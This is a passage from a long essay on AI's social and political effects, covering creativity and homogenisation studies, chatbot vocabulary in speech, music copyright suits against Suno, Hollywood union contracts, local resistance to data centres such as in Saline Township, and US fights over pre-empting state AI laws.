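AI can also change the arts without replacing anyone, if it leads writers towards the same ideas. The best-known evidence is Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One randomly chosen group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

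Readers rated stories by writers with access to five AI-generated ideas 8.1 per cent higher for novelty than stories by unaided writers, and 9 per cent higher for "usefulness", meaning how well the story suited its audience and how likely it was to be published as a book. Nearly all the benefit went to less creative writers. The researchers had measured creativity beforehand by asking each writer for ten words as different from one another as possible. With the five ideas, the less creative writers' stories scored about as well as those of the most creative writers.

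The researchers compared the stories using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. On a 100-point similarity scale, access to AI brought a story 0.7 to 0.9 points closer to its group's average, which is about a tenth of the range among the unaided stories. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. One AI-assisted submission gives a magazine a slightly better story, but if all its contributors use AI, the magazine has less variety to choose from.

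Later research suggests that this finding holds more widely. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that people who worked with AI were modestly more creative, but the diversity of their ideas fell by about 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories from ten models with human stories from a Reddit writing forum and found that the models' stories were consistently more alike. The most advanced models in particular wrote a kind of average story, which might resemble any one human story, but their stories as a group lacked the variety of a human collection. Telling a model what to avoid made little difference, and neither did raising its "temperature", the setting that controls how random its word choices are.

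As with homework, the effect of AI on writing also depends a lot on whether people keep working after the chatbot has answered. In an experiment in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), many of the AI drafts began alike, for instance with "I woke up in", but the stories became steadily more varied as people edited them. Groups with different incentives began to diverge after about 12 minutes, when enough people had stopped asking for drafts and started changing them.

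Human revision doesn't always add variety. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), people revised some stories twice and AI revised others twice, aiming to make them more creative. The stories revised by people became more alike and those revised by AI became slightly less alike, although the ones revised by people remained much more varied. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) suggests another remedy, giving writers AI partners with different personalities. A company could build that into a writing tool, but most people use one of a few general chatbots.

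These experiments measure short pieces that participants wrote for researchers. A novelist spends years on a book, works with an editor, and loses readers if the book resembles the previous one. Nobody has shown that AI has made published fiction as a whole more uniform.

### Chatbot words in human speech

Evidence from outside the laboratory is better for vocabulary. ChatGPT uses some words, such as "delve" and "meticulous", far more often than people did before its release. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, which found that use of these words rose abruptly after ChatGPT appeared. The analysts attributed the rise to ChatGPT after comparing actual use with a "synthetic control", an estimate of how often people would have used the words without ChatGPT, based on other words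 with similar earlier trends.

Talks can be misleading evidence of how AI affects speech, because the speaker may be reading a script that ChatGPT wrote. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) therefore looked at unscripted speech. It found a moderate shift towards some of the words that chatbots use unusually often, but "delve" did not rise significantly. Some of the words may have been spreading already, and chatbots may only have sped them up. As the paper notes, nobody can observe the same years without chatbots to check.

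The change is larger in scientific writing and easier to explain, because it mostly reflects researchers using AI to write. The review cites an estimate that they used a language model on at least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. The podcasts suggest that people have also picked up AI's habits themselves.

The models seem to prefer these words because they were trained on people's ratings of their answers. Those ratings are a proxy for good writing, and optimising for them appears to have made the models overuse certain words. Podcasters then repeat the words, and some of what they say may end up in the training data of later models, as the Sydney conversations did.

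### Do machines now select culture?

Kulveit and colleagues warn that machines could increasingly help choose which ideas spread. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, goes further, describing a future in which AI makes most cultural works, decides which ones reach people, and replaces people as conversation partners. He thinks people might not notice the change, because culture shapes what they want, and those whose tastes had changed would not feel they had lost anything.

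The spread of vocabulary is a small example of machines influencing which expressions people adopt, but someone who starts saying "meticulous" hasn't changed her values. People can also control what an algorithm favours even when it determines what listeners hear. Deezer's recommendation system selects music automatically, but it disfavours AI tracks because managers decided that it should.

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Sahoo would measure how much widely consumed culture comes from people, and he would weight each work by the attention it receives. The weighting matters a great deal because AI makes about half of the new music uploaded to Deezer on its busiest days, but at least 97 per cent of listening still goes to other music.

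Public opinion so far suggests that people will notice. In the 2026 survey, 67 per cent thought AI could lead to a loss of creativity in music, up from 64 per cent a year earlier. The share of Americans who called AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 percentage points to 37 per cent. Sahoo's claim is hard to test, though, because if people become content with AI music, he could interpret that as a sign that it had already changed their tastes.

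### More people able to create

The same tools let people make things they could not have made before. Someone who writes lyrics but can't sing or afford a studio can hear her song performed the same evening. Doshi and Hauser's results support this for writing, since AI nearly closed the gap between less and more creative writers. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a review of workplace research, describes AI as both "a creative equalizer and a creative homogenizer". For a birthday song or a school play, it hardly matters if thousands of other works are similar, because each audience hears only one.

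In Brazil, 61 per cent of people surveyed by Ipsos said AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35 per cent across all eight countries in the survey.

The benefit is smaller for people who want an audience. Listeners' time doesn't grow with the number of songs released, so a new musician may struggle more to find listeners even if making a record is easier. Doshi and Hauser's participants also wrote the stories themselves after receiving an idea, so we can infer little from their results about someone who types one sentence into a song generator. That person may learn as little about music as the Turkish students with the plain chatbot learned about mathematics.

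### Screenwriters and actors

The best-organised resistance came from Hollywood. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, struck for 148 days, according to an article on Rutgers University's website. Pay and staffing were major issues alongside AI. The WGA's summary of the resulting contract lists four terms on AI:

- Text from AI does not count as literary or source material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or rights.
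- Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require them to.
- A company must tell a writer if the material it gives her includes AI-generated text.
- The union keeps the right to argue that training AI on writers' scripts is illegal.

The first term blocks a studio from saving money by having a chatbot produce a poor first draft, hiring a writer to "revise" it, and treating her as the second author of her own script. The contract allows AI in the writing process but makes it harder for studios to use it against writers.

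The next contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps these terms. It also requires companies to tell the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and lets the union ask to discuss payment, according to the WGA's summary. Writers won neither a guaranteed fee nor the right to refuse such licensing. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI. The union's priority was its health fund, which had suffered from rising medical costs and a shrinking industry. Members approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456, the WGA (2026) announced.

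Film and television actors also agreed to a four-year contract without a strike. Dalton (2026) reported in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that the union's leaders say the contract protects actors against synthetic performers.

Studios accepted the 2023 terms again when nobody was on strike, so the terms can't have been very costly to them. The terms might not survive if AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much as human ones, and the 2030 negotiations may provide a test. The contract also binds only companies that have signed it. Most musicians on streaming services have no comparable protection, because the service isn't their employer and would barely be affected if a few thousand of them withdrew their songs.

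### Labels, filters and bans

Musicians therefore depend more on the platforms. Deezer has labelled albums with fully AI-made tracks since June 2025, and Billboard uses Deezer's detector to identify AI tracks in its charts. In October 2026, Deezer promised that users would be able to hide AI music in searches by the end of the year. It also plans to delete AI tracks that people use for fraud and those that nobody has played for six months. Deleting unplayed tracks will remove some hobbyists' songs along with abandoned spam. In January 2026, Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from musicians, banned music made wholly or largely by AI.

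In a 2026 survey, 80 per cent of respondents wanted labels on both fully AI-made and AI-assisted music, and 60 per cent wanted fully AI-made tracks kept out of the main charts, up from 52 per cent in 2025. Only 41 per cent of streaming users wanted to filter these tracks out altogether, and 61 per cent would listen at least once out of curiosity. Deezer paid for the survey and sells a product that makes such labels possible, but the answers are plausible from people who had found they couldn't tell AI-made music from human-made music by ear.

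AI-assisted music will be much harder to label than fully generated music. A detector can recognise a track made entirely by a generator, but a producer who used AI only to clean up a recording or suggest a chord may leave no trace of it. Platforms would have to rely on musicians to declare their use of AI, so only the honest ones would be labelled.

### Music copyright in Germany and the United States

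Court rulings could affect the music generators themselves. On 31 July 2026 a Munich court largely upheld a claim against Suno by GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters and composers. The case concerned six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court found that Suno's model had memorised the songs and could reproduce them from fairly simple prompts. It treated the memorised versions as copies, and held that they were not covered by Europe's exception for text and data mining, which allows some automated analysis of protected works.

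The law firm CMS notes that the court ordered Suno to stop using the songs without permission, disclose information about its use of them and pay damages, but that the judgment is not yet final. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* adds that the court also found a breach of American copyright law, because Suno had trained its model in the United States. GEMA had won a similar case against OpenAI over song lyrics in November 2025, and OpenAI has appealed.

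American courts have not yet decided whether training a music generator is fair use, which is also at issue in the newspapers' lawsuits. Record companies sued Suno in June 2024. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reported that Warner later settled and became Suno's partner, and that Suno now trains on licensed music. Universal and Sony sued again in September, arguing that Suno had found a roundabout way to train its newest models on unlicensed songs, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026). The second suit covers more than 60,000 recordings. On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause that suit until there is a ruling on fair use in the first case (PayAuthors, 2026, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*).

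A win for the record companies would force AI companies to pay for training, but it wouldn't stop AI songs from competing with human ones. A generator licensed for all its training recordings could still add 90,000 tracks a day, and each play would take as much from a royalty pool as before. Licence fees also go first to the rights holder, which is often a record company rather than the performer. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal over money from their AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

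## Political opposition to AI: data centres and the fight over state laws

Screenwriters and musicians have fought AI mainly with contracts and lawsuits. Other opponents try to block construction of the data centres that AI runs on, or to restrict AI by law. Their record tests the view that societies have enough friction to slow AI down while they adjust to it.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies. They break AI's spread into steps. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into a product, such as a program that helps write code. People begin to use the product, and eventually organisations rearrange their work around it.

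A company can release a better AI model within months, but a hospital that wants to use it for diagnosis first has to test it, train its staff, change its record-keeping and satisfy regulators. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI wherever mistakes can do serious harm.

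This matters for Kulveit and colleagues' argument because institutions can stop depending on people only as fast as organisations hand work to AI. If that takes decades, voters and courts will have time to notice what is going wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose drastic restrictions aimed at a hypothetical superintelligence. But a review in Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes or environmental damage.

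### How the predictions look in late 2026

The prediction of a gap between what AI can do and what people gain from it has held up fairly well. In research reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads had not risen to match. Programmers were among the first to adopt AI, so other professions may take longer to benefit.

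The essay's expectations about AI's abilities have held up less well. It said there were few real-world mental tasks at which AI could far outperform trained people. In November 2026, AI systems proved that VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the result that month. The essay also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since changed more opinions than elite debaters did, but nobody asked the participants to act against their interests, so this prediction remains untested.

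AI use has spread very quickly, measured by number of users. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor give more weight to how much people use AI than to how many have tried it. They cite a 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

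The claim that law slows the riskiest uses looks too confident, because legal limits slow adoption much less when officials can act first and answer to a judge afterwards. Officials cancelled the humanities grants within weeks, and the court did not rule until more than a year later.

### Who can block a change

Much of the friction in Narayanan and Kapoor's account is unplanned. Opponents can also block a change deliberately if they win over a veto player, a person or body whose agreement the change requires. A data-centre developer may need a local board to rezone the land and a state regulator to approve the power supply. A bill in Congress needs approval from the House, the Senate and usually the president.

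Veto players, whose agreement is needed for a change, protect the status quo, whatever it is. A local board can stop a data centre from being built on a maize field. Where a state already regulates AI, members of Congress can protect its law by blocking a federal bill that would override it. The same power to block bills protects AI companies from new rules if nobody regulates AI yet. The side that wants a change can also improve its offer, for example by paying for fire engines, until a reluctant board approves the project.

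### Data centres blocked and delayed

The research group Data Center Watch counts American data centre projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Fortune (2026) reports its total for 2025, and Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) give the figures for the next two quarters. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives the latest count, from the climate consultancy Relae.

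| Period | What the group counted | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Blocked or stalled | 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

The last row is lower partly because Relae leaves out delays. It counted seven cancellations in the third quarter of 2025 and 16 a year later. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

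Most projects still go ahead. Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* reports that activists or residents were contesting 99 of 770 planned data centres in January 2026, and that about 40 per cent of projects that face sustained opposition are cancelled. If opposition to all 99 were sustained, about 40 would be cancelled, or 5 per cent of the total. That share has probably risen since, but construction reached a record in the first half of 2026 (Matt Vincent, 2026, *CBRE: Record Data Center Construction Fails to Ease Capacity Crunch*).

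The dollar figures are also a poor measure of lost computing power. They come from developers' announcements of projects, some of which would have failed anyway, and a company that loses one site can look for another. Data Center Watch sells reports on political risk and Relae advises companies, so both benefit when developers take opposition seriously. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists limited power supplies and shortages of grid equipment, as well as opposition, as causes of delay.

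Resistance to data centres has grown as more are built. Jedlička says disempowerment scenarios leave out this kind of negative feedback. By mid-2026 Data Center Watch had identified 843 opposition groups in 49 states. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of the year, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* notes that New York's governor has since introduced the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that AI companies use.

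### Saline Township's refusal

Saline Township is a farming community of about 2,200 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan. In 2025 the developer Related Digital asked the township board to rezone 575 acres for industry so that it could build a data centre on farmland there for Oracle and OpenAI. On 10 September the board refused by four votes to one. Its treasurer said that the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that local emergency services weren't ready for it (Planet Detroit, 2025).

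Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later. They accused the township of exclusionary zoning, which means unreasonably shutting out a legitimate use of land. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* explains that the township had an industrial zoning category but had never applied it to any land. The township's lawyers thought the case would be hard to win and warned that the landowners might also claim damages. In October, after a two-hour closed meeting, the board voted four to one to settle, with the township supervisor, James Marion, voting against.

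The settlement limits the data centre to 250 acres and 55 decibels of noise, and forbids it to use water for cooling. The developer, Related Digital, agreed to pay $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and community projects, which was 0.2 per cent of the project's reported cost of $7 billion. It also expected the site to bring in at least $1.6 million a year for the township and $8 million for schools.

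Residents kept fighting after the settlement. A judge refused to let a neighbour intervene in the case, according to Planet Detroit. The board rezoned the land in January 2026 and reversed the decision two weeks later, which left residents with no rezoning to challenge in a referendum. ClickOnDetroit (2026) reported that the township's lawyer said construction would go ahead under the settlement anyway.

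Other officials could still have stopped the project, but Michigan's utility regulators unanimously approved its power supply in December 2025 (Bloomberg's *Oracle, OpenAI Approved to Power Michigan Data Center*). The state's attorney general appealed, arguing that heavily redacted contracts didn't prove other customers would be protected from higher bills. By April 2026 the developers had their financing and major construction was under way (Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center*, 2026).

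The board could refuse to rezone the land, but it couldn't afford to lose in court. Its lawyer thought communities that already had industrial land would be better able to resist. House (2026) reported in *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin* that in October 2026 Delhi, another Michigan township, told developers to "cease all efforts" days after they announced their interest.

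Voters can also get an approval reversed. In 2023, the town council of Warrenton, Virginia, approved an Amazon data centre by four votes to three. All four members who voted for it lost their seats in the next election, and the new council reversed the decision. A court later found the permit illegal. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a study written for Relae, then called Carbon Direct, describes the case as part of its review of 46 stopped or stalled projects.

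### Water, power prices and secrecy

Most of the objections Gutierrez recorded concern the data centres themselves rather than what AI does. He cites a review of press coverage in which water came up in more than 40 per cent of the disputes in 2025, ahead of energy use and electricity prices. In the seven cases he studied closely, the most consistent complaint was secrecy. In Franklin Township, Indiana, Google used a shell company to hide its involvement for nearly six months, until a resident's request for public records helped a journalist identify it. Google withdrew its plan minutes before the deciding vote.

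Residents worry about power prices because a utility may have to build new lines and power plants to supply a data centre. If the work costs $500 million and the data centre pays $300 million, 2 million other customers sharing the rest equally would each pay $100. "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility," one resident complained (Fortune, 2026). The Saline site will draw about a quarter as much power as its utility now supplies at peak times. The utility says other customers' rates won't rise because of it.

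A developer can meet many of these objections without changing anything about AI, by cooling the building with air, paying for its own power equipment and telling residents early who will use the site. Data-centre protests may therefore make computing more expensive, but they are an indirect way to influence whether a court or newspaper uses AI. The protests have still taught thousands of people how to organise against technology companies, which could be useful in later disputes.

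### The attempt to override state laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so states have written their own. Many AI companies would prefer a single federal law that overrides, or pre-empts, the state ones.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors objected to the provision, although their own party had written the bill. Tennessee protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and one of its Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn, negotiated a weaker version of the provision before turning against it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but did not succeed.

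President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) sets out the main steps:

- In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
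- In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a draft statement. It argues that federal rules already override laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. But a lawsuit can put pressure on a state even without a ruling. xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's broad 2024 AI law in court, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder one. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were only part of the pressure, since the governor had doubts about the original law when he signed it and legislators had already postponed it.

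In June 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the leading AI companies would have to undergo audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

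The two representatives' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed changing it to "floor preemption", under which states could go further than the federal law but not fall short of it. If the federal law required companies to report a serious incident within ten days, a state could require a report within five but couldn't allow 20. It would be harder to decide which law is stricter if one required faster reports and the other more detailed ones.

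Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, as Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) note in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, but Trump can veto their bills. Any federal AI law will therefore need either the support of both chambers and Trump's agreement, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Few proposals are likely to get either, and states can keep their laws while Congress and the president disagree.

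### A ban, a voluntary accord and a blockade

Some opponents want much more than state rules. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The magazine Reason, which opposes the bill, reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Reason argues that some of today's systems would become illegal. The same veto players who can block any other bill can block this one, and they would have to agree to far more than they would for the FRONTIER Act.

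The White House chose a much weaker measure that needed no vote. On 29 September, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Because the accord did not go through Congress, it took effect quickly, but companies can break their commitments without breaking the law.

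A few protesters have deliberately broken the law. Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, helped organise a blockade of OpenAI's entrance in San Francisco and refused to leave when the police arrived. According to *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026), in August 2026 she became the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against AI. Holdo, a political scientist, argues that democracies need disruptive protest because it makes people face problems they would rather ignore. He adds that police in several countries have used facial recognition on protesters, and cites a report that Anthropic was registering anti-AI protesters for a predictive surveillance system.

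Kaufmyn wanted to "sound the alarm", and her sentencing brought the protest wide publicity. The protest didn't stop OpenAI's work, and a blockade could do so only if many more people were willing to go to jail. By contrast, a township board can delay a data centre with one vote. Civil disobedience probably has more effect if it persuades people who have a vote.

### Where friction fails

So many people in Washington can block legislation that it is hard to cancel Colorado's rules and equally hard to pass national ones. When House Democrats rejected the June draft, they protected state laws but also delayed compulsory audits of the companies building the most powerful models. Such delays benefit the companies wherever no state has acted, because AI can advance a long way while legislators negotiate.

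Communities also differ in their power to resist. Of the 46 projects Gutierrez studied, only four were in areas in the top fifth nationally for their share of people of colour, and only two were in areas in the top fifth for low incomes. If developers had proposed projects evenly across the country, one might expect up to nine in each group. Poorer communities may lose more often, or developers may propose fewer projects there. The study leaves out projects that succeeded, so it can't show which explanation is right.

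Poorer communities can block data centres with outside help. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, where incomes are well below the national average, environmental lawyers released a Harvard study of the pollution from a planned data centre's gas plant. Three days later, the county board rejected the project by six votes to one. But if developers respond by moving to communities without lawyers or organised groups, local vetoes will shift the burden more than they reduce it.

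Companies can also spend money to weaken resistance. Leading the Future, a super PAC, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs are American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports candidates who favour light national rules. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety.

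Political spending on AI comes from both sides and doesn't always succeed. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ten-year freeze on state AI laws despite heavy lobbying for it. But industry lobbyists need only one winning vote to override the states, so they can keep trying after several losses, and their opponents have to defeat every attempt.

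Veto players matter least where individuals adopt AI on their own, since using a chatbot requires no zoning approval. The Chinese students who let AI do their homework and the readers who read only Google's summaries changed schools and newspapers through millions of separate choices. Even if Saline's residents had kept the data centre out, they would have had no say over whether a local teenager used ChatGPT for her essay. Her school could give her a supervised exam, but it would have to make that decision itself.
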